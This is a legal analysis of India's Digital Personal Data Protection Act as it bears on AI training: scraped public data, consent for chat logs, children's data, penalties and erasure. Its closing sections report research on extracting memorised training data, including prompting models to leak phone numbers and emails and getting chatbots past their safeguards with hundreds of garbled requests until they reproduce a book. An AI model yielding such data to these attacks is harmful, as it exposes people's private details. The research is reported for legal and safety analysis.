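Commentators usually say the Act does not cover court judgments, but this depends on whether the court has a duty to publish them. The criminal procedure code of 2023 directs courts to upload judgments within seven days "as far as practicable", which probably creates such a duty. The case for exemption is weaker when a tribunal uploads its orders only as a matter of practice. Indian law generally forbids publishing a rape victim's name. If a court leaves the name in a judgment by mistake, the court has no duty to publish it, and the name remains protected wherever a crawler finds it.

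If a hacker posts a hospital's patient list on an open forum, anyone can download it, but the Act still covers the whole list because the patients did not publish it and the hacker had no legal duty to. A developer that finds the file in its crawl needs consent or a legitimate use to process it, and will almost certainly have neither.

The Act is much harder to apply to deleted posts. Suppose a student writes about her depression in 2027, a developer copies the post, she deletes it in 2028, and the developer trains a new model on the copy in 2029. The section refers to data that "is made" publicly available. The student would argue from the present tense that each new use is fresh processing, so the Act applies once the post is gone. The developer would reply that "is made" only identifies who published the data, and that the illustration refers to someone who "has" made her data available.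 Both readings are possible. Darugar and Rajkotwala note that neither the Act nor the Rules settle how long data remains public, and they want the Board to prevent temporary exposure from causing a permanent loss of protection. The student's reading would serve that aim but require developers to keep checking whether old pages were still online.

Some platforms make profiles public unless the user changes a setting. Darugar and Rajkotwala would ask whether the user made a meaningful choice, and would not count a default as one. But Parliament, which required "a clear affirmative action" for consent in section 6, did not include those words in section 3. A post that the user typed and sent to an open page is probably excluded from the Act even if she never looked at the settings. She has a stronger claim to protection for information that the platform exposed by itself, such as her location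 or contact list, because she did nothing to publish it.

If an aggregator republishes the Pune teacher's post about migraine tablets, the better view is that the copy is excluded while her original remains online. The aggregator had no duty to publish it, but the exclusion attaches to the data, and she made that data public. The same reasoning should apply to a company filing copied to a business directory. If she deletes the original and the copy survives, the problem of the deleted post returns, with the complication that the data is still publicly available but no longer because of her.

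### A thousand scraped pages

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 pages containing personal data from its crawl and sorts them according to the readings above.

| Kind of page | Pages | Position under the Act |
|---|---:|---|
| Posts whose authors write only about themselves | 300 | Outside |
| Official records published under a legal duty | 100 | Outside |
| News reports about named people | 250 | Wholly or partly inside |
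| Posts that also describe or picture other people | 150 | Partly inside |
| Pages from leaked databases | 30 | Inside |
| Staff lists and similar pages put up by organisations | 100 | Unclear |
| Copies with no sign of their origin | 70 | Unclear |

Only 400 pages are wholly outside the Act. At least 430 contain data for which the developer needs another legal basis, and the total could be as high as 600 because another 170 are unclear. The Nagpur clinic's page is one of the unclear ones because it doesn't show how the clinic got the doctors' mobile numbers. If the doctors provided them so that patients could call, they arguably caused the publication, but they did not if a clerk copied the numbers from personnel files.

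Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to read and classify a page and earns ₹300 an hour. The 1,000 pages would take 100 hours and cost ₹30,000. A billion pages, which is not a large crawl by industry standards, would cost ₹3,000 crore. This is sixty times the ₹50 crore cap on the penalty for processing without a legal basis, if the Board treats the whole crawl as one breach. The developer would still be unable to classify the unclear pages, because they don't contain the information it needs.

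Software can do the sorting far more cheaply, but it makes mistakes. A filter might keep 360 of the 400 safe pages and also let through 30 of the other 600. The developer would then have 390 pages, one in thirteen of them unsafe or doubtful. At the same rate, a billion pages would leave 30 million unsafe or doubtful ones in the data. The Act does not set an acceptable error rate. But under section 33 the Board can impose a penalty only for a "significant" breach, and it must consider what the company did to reduce the harm. A developer that filtered carefully would therefore be in a much better position than one that did not try.

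A dispute could also depend on who has to prove where the data came from. Section 6(10) requires the developer to prove consent, but the Act has no matching rule for the exclusion. If the Board expects the developer to show that each person published her own data, the developer cannot use most of the pages where this is unclear. If the complainant must show that she did not publish it, the developer can keep those pages until somebody objects, and people rarely know that their data is in a training set.

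### Whether the exclusion is a licence to train

Several practitioners treat the exclusion as broad permission. The law firm JSA (2024) tells clients that the Act exempts publicly available data, "allowing unrestricted use" for training models, including by scraping. The Chambers legal guide is more cautious, concluding that training on public data sets "may not fall foul" of the Act. They are right about data that is actually excluded. India Briefing notes that the Act has no separate rule for AI training data and does not expressly cover excluded data when a company uses it for AI. But it also advises companies to check first whether the data falls within an exclusion. JSA's summary omits this check, which is needed because public availability is only half of the statutory test.

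Darugar and Rajkotwala add that a developer can't rely on the exclusion for a whole pipeline when only some of its data qualifies. If a company trains on public posts together with its customers' messages, the Act governs what it does with the messages. They accept that the Board has no power over a model trained only on excluded data, and that only Parliament could change this.

Ministers have taken almost the opposite position. Ayush Sahay, a lawyer writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that junior electronics and IT minister Jitin Prasada told the Rajya Sabha (the upper house) in August 2024 that the Act's consent requirement covers the scraping of public user data. Prasada's written answer of 7 February 2025, *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2025), also lists "web scraping of publicly available user data"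 among the activities for which organisations must obtain consent. It warns of penalties of up to ₹250 crore but does not mention section 3(c)(ii).

The minister's answer is wrong as a general account of the Act. It contradicts the illustration about X, and a minister cannot amend a statute by answering a question. It also gives the cap for security failures instead of the lower one for processing without consent, and no part of the Act was in force at the time. But the answer is correct for the large amount of public data that falls outside both parts of the exclusion, such as the trader's arrest or the wedding guest's face. Even for that data, Sahay objects that a company scraping at scale cannot realistically give each person an itemised notice.

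The government has not settled on one view since. In December 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Lok Sabha that anyone using citizens' personal data would need their consent, according to The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law*. The Home Ministry, defending scraping by security agencies, told a parliamentary committee that the agencies gather no personal information from social media and that "privacy is never violated". The Federal's *Web scraping of public data does not violate privacy, says Home Ministry* covered the committee's report, tabled on 30 March 2026. Yet the ministry's own description of what scrapers extract includes names, phone numbers and images, which are personal data under the Act whether or not the exclusion applies to them. For developers, the text of the exclusion is a better guide than any of these statements.

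### The industry's complaint

The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), which represents internet companies, accepts that the exclusion has limits but objects to them. According to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*, it told the ministry that checking whether people had voluntarily published all the accessible data about them was "practically unfeasible". Data that a body published under a legal duty might also resurface elsewhere long afterwards. In a statement of 7 August 2025, carried in The Week's *Ambiguities in DPDP Act to publicly available data pose practical challenges* (2025), the association argued that the burden would fall hardest on start-ups and smaller companies.

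The thousand-page example suggests that IAMAI is right about the burden of checking. Its point about resurfacing is legally weaker if the exclusion also covers copies, but a developer still has to find out where a copy came from. Small organisations do face this problem. Sahay describes a research collective that wanted to build a multilingual model from parliamentary debates, official statements and recorded lectures, and was unsure whether it could. A member's remarks about herself are easy to assess, because she made them in public. For her remarks about other people, the collective must find a legal duty to publish the debates. It may well find that duty in the parliamentary rules, but not a similar one for the lectures.

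IAMAI asked for an amendment that would remove the barriers to training and fine-tuning on publicly available personal data. In the meantime, it wanted the government to use its power to grant exemptions from the Act to companies "processing personal data solely for training or fine-tuning of AI models". As Inc42 quotes it, this interim request is not limited to public data, so it would also cover a company that trained on private messages or hospital records. Two of the association's members, Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment, which runs Sony's television channels in India, disagreed with the submission.

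Parliament could meet the complaint more narrowly by protecting a developer that reasonably believed the person had published the data herself, an approach that Kaur and Thakare find in California's law. The developer would still have to remove obvious leaks and make some effort with news reports, but it would not have to trace every page. The final Rules, which came out three months after the submission, neither define "made publicly available" nor deal with scraped or republished data, as Darugar and Rajkotwala observe.

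### The argument that the exclusion is unconstitutional

Kaur and Thakare argue that the exclusion should be struck down because it fails two parts of the proportionality test. A restriction on a fundamental right must have a basis in law clear enough to give people fair notice, and they consider "caused to be made publicly available" too vague for that. They cite *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a vaguely worded offence of sending offensive messages online. They accept that the State may have a legitimate aim, such as encouraging AI or reducing the cost of compliance. But they think foreign laws show that less drastic means would work, and that the exclusion places the whole risk of misuse on the individual.

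Land records show why personal data published under a legal duty may still deserve protection. In the United States, these records existed to tell buyers who owned what, but once they were digital, commercial firms traded them for marketing and profiling. An Indian landowner has no choice about appearing in a public register, so it is hard to claim that she gave up her privacy by appearing there. Cambridge Analytica is a less useful example. The firm obtained Facebook data largely through a quiz app that also collected information about users' friends. Much of that data was never on public pages, so the exemption for public data in section 3(c)(ii) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 would not have covered it.

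The State can argue, before a court reaches the proportionality test, that the exclusion only leaves private companies as free as they were before the Act, and that a decision not to regulate is not obviously a restriction on privacy. Kaur and Thakare therefore have to rely instead on the State's duty to protect people from companies. A vague phrase is also less harmful here than in a criminal statute such as the one in *Shreya Singhal*, because a court can interpret it narrowly, for instance by requiring a deliberate act before it finds that someone "caused" publication. Darugar and Rajkotwala favour narrow interpretation, and think courts must otherwise apply the exclusion as it stands unless they hold it unconstitutional.

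A successful challenge would create a further problem, because the Act, unlike the earlier Bills, has no separate route for public data. If the Court struck down section 3(c)(ii), a search engine that indexed X's blog would need her consent, and so might a historian quoting it, unless some exemption applied. A court that noticed this would probably prefer to narrow the exclusion, but the government would still have to defend it without a recorded reason for introducing it.

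The challenge therefore seems more likely to lead to a narrow reading of the exemption for public data than to bring all such data under the Act. A narrow reading would help the wedding guest and perhaps the user whose profile is public by default, but not someone who deliberately posted about her illness and now objects to AI training.

### Other laws that reach scraping

Collecting data that the DPDP Act does not cover can still be unlawful. Section 43 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 makes a person liable to pay compensation for accessing a computer system, or copying data from it, without permission from the owner or the person in charge of it. Section 66 makes the same conduct a crime if it is dishonest or fraudulent. Both sections, unlike section 43A, will remain in force after May 2027.

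Prasada relied on section 43 in his 2025 answer. Sahay replies that it punishes unauthorised access and does not address scraping from sites that anyone can see. The section also mentions downloading and copying, but a site that serves its pages to every visitor can be taken to permit at least ordinary access. The site owner's case is much stronger if the developer got around a login or a technical block. If the owner only used a file to tell crawlers to stay away, the case falls in between, because the owner refused access without enforcing the refusal. In each case, the owner can most easily show a lack of permission, but may be happy to sell the same posts to a developer.

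Contract law has a similar limit. Legal Service India's *Web Scraping and the Rise of AI* notes that scraping may breach a website's terms of service as well as copyright. Those terms bind a developer that accepted them by opening an account to collect data, but one whose software merely visited open pages can dispute that it agreed to anything. The teacher is not a party to any agreement between the forum and the developer, so under Indian contract law she generally can't enforce it.

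Copyright may protect a forum post that the DPDP Act does not cover because the writer published it herself. Copyright does not protect facts such as her name, illness or running route, but the words of the post are probably an original literary work. She owns the rights in them unless she gave them away in the forum's terms. The Copyright Act, 1957 allows fair dealing for purposes such as private use, research, criticism and reporting current events, but it has no express exception for training AI, so a developer may need permission to copy the post. The copyright in a news report belongs to the newspaper or the reporter, not to the person whose privacy is at stake. Court judgments can be used more freely than posts or news reports, since the Copyright Act generally allows people to reproduce them.

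Since November 2024, when the news agency ANI sued OpenAI over the use of its reports, the Delhi High Court has been considering how these rules apply to training. The issues include whether storing the reports and training on them infringes copyright, whether fair dealing excuses it, and whether an Indian court can hear the case when OpenAI's servers are abroad. The court had not ruled by the end of 2025. In December 2025 a committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which administers copyright law, proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access. Owners could not refuse but would receive royalties through a central body. Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act to introduce the licence. It would also not resolve the privacy question, because a newspaper that receives royalties for its report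 of the trader's arrest cannot consent on the trader's behalf.

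## Consent and purpose when data is not public

Much of the personal data that AI developers want was never public, such as chatbot logs, documents that users upload and datasets that companies sell to one another. From May 2027, a developer may train on this data only with consent or for one of the legitimate uses in section 7. Section 4 also requires a "lawful purpose", but this includes any purpose that the law does not expressly forbid, so building a commercial model qualifies.

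### Notice and consent

A company must give a person a notice before or when it asks for consent. Section 5, as published on India Code, requires the notice to set out the data, the purpose, and how to withdraw consent, raise a grievance and complain to the Board. Rule 3 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's Rules adds that people must be able to understand the notice on its own, so a paragraph deep in the terms of service is not enough. The notice must also list each item of data and describe the specific uses. People can ask to read it in English or any of the 22 languages in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule.

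Section 6 requires consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", and the person must give it by a clear affirmative action, so silence does not count. Consent covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. In Parliament's illustration, X downloads a telemedicine app that asks to use her data for medical services and to access her phone's contact list. She agrees to both, but her consent covers only the medical services, because the app can provide them without her contacts.

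This limit is weaker than it looks because it depends on how the company describes its purpose. The app in the illustration gives no reason for wanting the contacts. A developer that names training as a purpose can argue that it needs the chats for that purpose. The rule would still stop it from adding each user's phone number and location to the training data if the model learns nothing useful from them.

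People can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, and the company must then stop using their data within a reasonable time.

### The closed list in section 7

Some of the legitimate uses in section 7 are open only to the State. A private company can process data without consent to disclose information that the law requires it to give the State, to obey a court order, or to respond to a medical emergency, an epidemic or a disaster. It can also use data that people have volunteered, and data it needs as an employer.

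Section 7 does not list contract or legitimate interests as grounds for processing personal data. So a company cannot rely on its agreement with a user including training, or on training doing the user little harm. *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, contrasts this with European and Brazilian law, which recognise both grounds. *How Does the DPDP Act Regulate AI Training and Automated Decision-Making*, from the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, also finds no general ground for commercial AI training in section 7.

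Employers have the most freedom to use personal data without consent. Section 7(i) covers "the purposes of employment" and protecting the employer from loss, such as by preventing corporate espionage or safeguarding trade secrets. A company could probably train a model on staff emails to detect leaks. Training a general writing assistant on the same emails would be harder to justify, although "the purposes of employment" is a broad phrase and the clause has no test of necessity. Customers who wrote to those employees would have a stronger objection than the employees to the writing assistant.

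### "We use your chats to improve our models"

Chatbot companies often tell users something like this. The legal effect depends on whether training counts as a separate purpose, as part of the service, or as a use for which people volunteer their data.

If training is a separate purpose, the company must describe it in the notice and ask for consent to it. The sentence above is too vague because it does not identify the models. "We will use the text of your conversations to train later versions of this chatbot" comes closer to what rule 3 requires.

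A chatbot can help someone write a letter to her landlord without later training on it, just as the telemedicine app works without the contact list. This weakens an argument a company might make, that it offers a chatbot that keeps improving, so training is part of the service and one consent covers everything. The argument does fit some uses of a chat, such as remembering what the user wrote last week or finding out why an answer failed.

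The Act is less clear on whether the company may turn away users who refuse to let it train on their data. The 2019 Bill would have expressly barred companies from making a service conditional on consent to unnecessary processing. A developer could argue that Parliament deliberately left that clause out of the Act, and that under section 6(5) people bear the consequences of withdrawing consent. But the Act added the word "unconditional" to its requirements for consent, which suggests that the word replaced the missing clause. The illustration to section 6(5) also concerns data that a shop needs to take a customer's orders. The better view is that a chatbot company must serve people who decline training.

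A developer's cleverest argument relies on section 7(a), which allows a company to use data for the specified purpose for which someone voluntarily provided it, unless she indicates that she does not consent. The Act defines "specified purpose" as the purpose stated in the company's notice. If the notice mentions training and a user keeps chatting, the company could argue that she has voluntarily provided her chats for training and must opt out if she objects.

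The wording of section 7(a) allows a company to train on a user's data if it gives her notice and she doesn't object, but the clause's illustrations suggest a narrower reading. In one, a customer gives a pharmacy her details and asks for a receipt by text message, and the pharmacy may use them to send it. In the other, someone looking for a flat sends his details to a broker, who may use them to help him but must stop once he no longer needs help. If notice and silence were enough, hardly any company would need the affirmative action that section 6 requires for consent. Section 7(a) covers using a user's data to answer her question, but probably not to train on it. It could cover training if she presses a button to donate a particular conversation for that purpose.

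A developer that treats training as a separate purpose and asks for it with its own unticked box avoids the whole argument.

### Other people's data, and purchased data

A user's consent does not cover the other people she writes about. If she pastes her brother's blood test into a chatbot, only he can consent to its use, and section 7(a) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers only data that people provide about themselves. The company can still plausibly defend answering her, because she is using the test for a family purpose, which the Act does not regulate, and the company is carrying out her request. That defence does not extend to training, which is the company's own purpose, so the company has to remove the brother's data before training or leave the chat out.

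Uploaded documents raise the same problem on a larger scale. If a recruiter uploads forty CVs and asks for a shortlist, the recruiter's employer is the data fiduciary and the AI company is its processor. To train on the CVs, the AI company would need consent from forty people it has never dealt with.

A company that buys a dataset also becomes a data fiduciary, and it cannot rely on the seller's assurance that everyone agreed. Section 6(10) requires the buyer to prove that it gave the notice itself and that each person consented to its processing. Read literally, this would rule out nearly all purchased data. A more practical reading would accept a notice from the seller that named the buyer and described the training, but people who gave their data to a shopping app years ago will not have seen one. The seller must also make sure that data it discloses to another fiduciary is complete, accurate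 and consistent, and tell people on request who received it.

### A bank fine-tunes its help desk

A bank that wants to fine-tune a chatbot on past customer messages faces most of these problems at once. In a hypothetical case, the bank holds 100,000 support chats in September 2027, each from a different customer, and hires an AI company to do the fine-tuning. The two need a valid contract, which should forbid the AI company from keeping the chats for its own models.

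The bank first has to find every copy of the chats. Customer data may be in backups, laptops, email and vendors' systems as well as the main databases (Mohan, 2026, *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test*). The bank then sorts the chats by what each customer agreed to.

| Chats | Number | Basis for training | Usable |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Before 2025, when the terms covered only complaints | 60,000 | New consent, which one customer in ten gives | 6,000 |
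| 2025 to May 2027, when the terms mentioned training | 25,000 | Earlier consent, which 5% withdraw | 23,750 |
| After May 2027, with a separate box for training | 15,000 | Consent, which 40% give | 6,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 35,750 |

Section 5(2) lets the bank keep using the oldest chats to handle complaints once it has sent the customers a notice. Training is a different purpose, and King Stubb & Kasiva advises companies not to assume that an old consent covers it. The bank therefore asks all 60,000 customers for consent and can train only on the chats of those who give it.

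Most of the usable chats date from 2025 to May 2027, and without them the bank has 12,000. They are also the chats it is least certain it can use. These customers clicked to accept terms that allowed the bank to train its automated assistant on their messages. The Act does not settle whether such a click counts as consent for section 5(2) or must meet the standard in section 6. The bank can argue that section 5(2) would achieve little if it applied only to consent in a form that no law yet required. A customer can reply that she never noticed one sentence in forty pages of terms, and that the bank cannot "continue" training it had not begun. The bank has the better argument on the text, but a cautious bank would ask for consent again.

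That may be enough, because fine-tuning often works with a few thousand good examples. The bank must still remove names, card numbers and account numbers, since a model can learn how to unblock a card without them. It must also remove what customers wrote about other people, such as details of a father's pension.

Removing the names from all 100,000 chats may not free the bank from needing consent. The Act does not cover data that no longer relates to an identifiable person, but King Stubb & Kasiva notes that replacing names with codes may not be enough. The bank could easily use its own records to identify a customer who wrote that her card failed at Kolhapur bus stand on Diwali night while she was taking her mother to hospital. It will usually have those records, because rule 8(3) requires companies to keep personal data and logs for at least a year after processing. A safer way to avoid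 needing consent is for staff to write sample conversations about common problems without using any customer's messages.

Other laws require the bank to keep some data for longer. Mohan cites the anti-money-laundering law, which makes banks keep transaction records for five years, and central bank directions on identity records. These rules override the duty to delete, but they do not allow the bank to train models on the data it keeps.

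The result would be different if the bank were training a model to detect fraud. Section 17(1)(c) lifts the consent rules for private companies as well as public bodies when they process data "in the interest of prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution" of an offence. The bank would still be responsible for the processing and for keeping the data secure. It could not use this exemption for the help desk merely because some customers write in about fraud.

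Once the chatbot is running, it may make decisions, such as rejecting a customer's claim that she didn't make a payment. Section 8(3) then requires the bank to ensure that the data behind the decision is complete, accurate and consistent. The customer can have wrong data corrected, but King Stubb & Kasiva observes that the Act gives her no general right to an explanation or to have a person review the decision.

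### Children's data

Some of a company's customers may be under eighteen, and section 9 requires the company to get verifiable consent from a parent before it processes any personal data about a child. The section makes no exception for the legitimate uses, so the company needs that consent even if a teenager volunteered her chats.

Under rule 10, the company must check that the supposed parent is an identifiable adult. It can use details it already holds, or an identity document or digital token from an authorised body. The rule does not mention checking that the adult is the child's parent. In all four of the rule's illustrations, someone tells the company that the account is for a child, so they do not show what a chatbot company must do about a fifteen-year-old who claims to be twenty. Section 9 still contains no exception for companies that did not know a user was a child. Under section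 43, the government's 2026 order on children's consent cannot contradict the Act.

Section 9 also bans tracking children, monitoring their behaviour and targeting advertising at them, even if a parent agrees. A chatbot that builds a record of a teenager's moods over several months could well break the ban. Training a model on many chats without following any one child is harder to describe as monitoring.

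Schools are exempt from the parental consent rule and the ban on monitoring children when they carry out educational activities. A school could therefore use an AI tutor that tracks each pupil's mistakes in algebra. The company that supplies the tutor can work under the exemption as the school's processor. If the company also trains its own products on the pupils' answers, it becomes a data fiduciary and needs the parents' consent, because it is not a school. No exemption lifts the separate ban on processing likely to harm a child's well-being.

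### Significant data fiduciaries

A large chatbot company is an obvious candidate for designation as a significant data fiduciary. It would then have to carry out an impact assessment and an audit every twelve months, and have the main findings sent to the Board. The impact assessment must describe the purpose of the processing and address the risks to people's rights, so a developer that trains on chats would have to state in writing why it does so and what the risks are.

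The check on "algorithmic software" in rule 13(3) applies only to software for "hosting, display, uploading, modification, publishing, transmission, storage, updating or sharing" of personal data, a list that does not include training. A chatbot that reveals someone's phone number is displaying or sharing it, so the developer should test for that. King Stubb & Kasiva also warns against treating the rule as a general requirement to test AI systems for fairness.

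Rule 13(4) could affect training more. It allows the government, on a committee's recommendation, to specify personal data that significant data fiduciaries must not send abroad. If the government specified chat logs, a foreign developer with that status would have to keep Indian users' logs in India and could not train on them in its data centres elsewhere.

The Act sets no threshold for designation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that whether an AI company is designated may therefore depend on how dangerous the government thinks the company's products are. The government cannot designate anyone until section 10 takes effect in May 2027. The ministry has proposed an earlier date, according to Mondaq's *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline*, but the ministry's November 2026 statement kept to the original timetable.

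### Consent managers

People who use several chatbots could eventually manage their consent to AI training in one place, through a consent manager. To register as a consent manager, a company must be incorporated in India and have a net worth of at least ₹2 crore. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, contrasts these managers, which owe their duties to the individual, with the consent tools on European websites, which work for the website's owner. An Indian consent manager must avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the data, and it must not be able to read the data that passes through it.

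The Rules give the example of a customer who uses the platform to tell one bank to send her statement to another. A developer could buy data lawfully in the same way, since the platform keeps a record of each notice and consent for at least seven years. This would work only for people who have joined the platform and companies connected to it. A consent manager cannot help a developer find the brother with the blood test, and individuals cannot use the platform before May 2027.

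### Foreign developers and outsourced work

The Act extends to processing abroad that is connected with serving people in India, so it clearly covers an American company that trains a model in Oregon on its Indian users' chats.

The Act's reach is less clear for data that a foreign company used before it had Indian users. The phrase "in connection with any activity related to" an offer is very wide, and a company that trains a chatbot for the world market usually means to offer it in India. A company that decides to enter India only after training has a better defence. So does a foreign laboratory that publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, and leaves others to build services with them. But an Indian start-up that fine-tunes the downloaded model on personal data must still comply with the Act.

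A foreign company that offers nothing in India is outside the Act even if it collects data about Indians. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that European law also covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour, and that the 2019 Bill would have covered profiling. Parliament left profiling out of the Act, so a foreign data broker could profile people in Chennai for clients in London without breaching it.

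Indian companies also process a great deal of foreign data for AI developers. If a firm in Hyderabad labels X-rays of patients in Germany under a contract with a German developer, section 17(1)(d) exempts the firm from the Act's rules on consent, patients' rights and transfers. The firm must still keep the data secure, and German law still applies to the developer. The exemption depends on where the patients are, so labelling X-rays from a hospital in Pune would require consent or a legitimate use.

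### Penalties

| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|
| Failing to take reasonable security precautions | ₹250 crore |
| Failing to report a data breach | ₹200 crore |
| Breaking the rules on children's data | ₹200 crore |
| Breaking the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries | ₹150 crore |
| Training without consent or a legitimate use, and most other breaches | ₹50 crore |

These penalties are caps, with no minimum, and the government can raise each to at most twice its original amount. For comparison, Mohan reports that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, imposed penalties of ₹53.78 crore in 353 cases in the financial year 2025, an average of about ₹15 lakh (1.5 million rupees). A single maximum fine for unlawful training would nearly equal that year's total.

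A developer under investigation can offer the Board an undertaking, for example to delete a dataset. If the Board accepts, it cannot take the matter further unless the developer breaks the undertaking. A foreign developer that ignores the Board could lose its Indian users, because section 37 lets the government block public access to a company's service if the Board has fined the company at least twice and advises the block.

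### What companies are changing, and whether consent can work

Just after the Rules came out, Kawale and Aryan (2025) reported in *Training AI models using data may need a rethink* that companies would have to reconsider training internal models on customer data, and remove the data of people who had not consented. Ashok Hariharan, who runs the identity-verification company IDfy, told them that the training data was a bigger problem than the finished models, because copies of it remain in the systems developers use to store old versions.

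Banks have started preparing. Beena Vaheed, an executive director of Bank of Baroda, told Mohan that the bank was adding notices and consent requests to its customer services, connecting applications to a consent platform and adding terms to vendor contracts. None of the steps she listed is specific to training models. Rishi Agrawal of the compliance company Teamlease RegTech said that a big bank's largest cost would be changing its own systems to request consent for each purpose, stop when customers withdraw it and delete data on time. His company sells compliance services, but the Act does require what he describes these systems doing.

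Unnamed policy experts cited by the news site Storyboard18 argue that consent has failed to prevent breaches or give people meaningful privacy, even in countries with more experience of it. They expect Indian companies to spend heavily on compliance for little gain, and start-ups to abandon some services. The Future of Privacy Forum, like Sahay, doubts that developers can realistically ask for consent from the people whose data they scrape.

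Doubt about whether consent can work is justified for a web crawl but much less so for chats. A chatbot company shows its users a screen every time they log in, and it can use that screen to ask whether it may train on their chats. Many people will click without reading, but if the box is unticked by default, the chats of those who do nothing stay out of the training data. Breaches are a poor measure of whether consent works, because the Act deals with them through a separate security duty.

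The critics have a stronger case about start-ups. A company with fifty million users can ask all of them for consent and build a large training set even if most refuse. A new company has no users to ask, and it will struggle to prove consent for data it buys. The consent rule may therefore protect users reasonably well while strengthening the companies that already have the most data.

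## Whether a trained model holds personal data, and what erasure requires

If a customer withdraws her consent after the bank has fine-tuned its chatbot on her chats, the bank can delete them from the training set in a few minutes, but the model may still be able to reproduce something she wrote. The Act requires the bank to erase her personal data but does not mention models, so the extent of the duty depends on whether the model holds any of that data.

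### What a company has to erase

When a person withdraws consent, section 6(6) requires the company to stop processing her data, and section 8(7) requires it to erase the data. The company must erase the data sooner if it can reasonably assume that the purpose has ended. She can also request erasure under section 12.

The right to erasure in section 12, as published on India Code, covers only data for which the person has "previously given consent", including data she volunteered. People who never agreed, such as the brother with the blood test and the Nagpur doctors, cannot use it. They can only complain to the Board that the developer had no legal basis for using their data.

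Section 12(3) also lets a company refuse erasure if it still needs the data for the purpose in its notice. A developer might refuse by saying it is still training models. Section 8(7) has no such exception, so a user who wants her chats erased should withdraw consent as well as request erasure.

If she does neither, it is hard to say when the purpose ends, because a company can keep training later versions of a chatbot indefinitely. The Rules set a limit of three years' inactivity for shopping and social media platforms with at least 2 crore (20 million) users in India and gaming platforms with at least 50 lakh (5 million), but the limit does not cover chatbot companies.

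Erasure may also have to wait, because the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's Rules require data and logs to be kept for at least one year. In the Rules' illustration of an e-book order, this minimum applies even if the customer deletes her account.

The developer's best argument for keeping the model is that the training was lawful and is over, since under section 6(5) withdrawing consent does not affect the legality of earlier processing. The customer can reply that storage is processing, so a company whose model holds her phone number is still processing it as long as it keeps the model.

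### How a model memorises text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training raises the probability of the tokens that followed in the training data. It may therefore make a particular phone number very probable after a particular sentence, even though the finished model contains no list of phone numbers.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model writes a ten-digit mobile number one digit at a time. If it has learned nothing about the number, each digit has about a 0.1 chance of being right, and the chance of getting all ten right is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If training has raised each chance to 0.9, the chance of getting the whole number right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so anyone who prompts the model a few times will probably see it.

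*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for memorisation, in which researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it writes the other 50 exactly. Short matches can mislead, because a model can finish a common phrase without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how often a model reproduces training text with how often it reproduces similar text it has never seen. On Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 reproduced unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing.

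The same comparison shows that a model can memorise text that no realistic number of prompts would extract. For some books, Cooper and colleagues showed that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages it would generate with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, because comparable unseen passages had even lower probabilities.

### What extraction experiments have found

The early studies extracted hundreds of exact passages from models that are now old. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, looked specifically at contact details. Maricato took 500 documents from the training data of Pythia, a family of small open models. Each document contained a real email address or phone number. Maricato gave the model the text just before the address or number, collected 32 answers and checked for an exact match. A second round with unrelated text ruled out details that the model would produce whatever the prompt.

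The largest Pythia model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters (internal numbers), leaked the details in 83 documents (16.6%), including 64 of the 300 email addresses and 19 of the 200 phone numbers. The rate was about three times as high in code as in prose, and it rose with model size, from 5.6% at 410 million parameters. The main experiments took less than 50 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), which would cost under ₹7,500 at an assumed ₹150 an hour.

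Maricato's attacker already has the text that comes before the phone number, which a stranger often will not have. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that needs no such text. When GPT-J-6B, an older open model, was given a blank email header 5,000 times, its replies contained on average 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. An attacker can collect addresses this way but cannot choose whose they are.

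Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted made-up biographies into training data a known number of times. After 16 repeats, an 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt gave the person's other details, but accuracy fell sharply when the prompt gave only the name. Training on five times as much other text reduced this memorisation.

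Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but they don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues asked four chatbots to continue books from their opening lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of it after the researchers tried 258 garbled versions of their request, while GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 attempts and stopped after one chapter. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

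A famous book appears on the web many times, so these figures are weak evidence about a phone number in a single chat. The doctors in Nagpur are at greater risk if business directories have copied the clinic's page. The risk may also depend on language. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models memorised more text in languages with less training data than in similar languages with more. If that holds in India, text in Konkani might be more exposed than text in Marathi.

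### Two European answers

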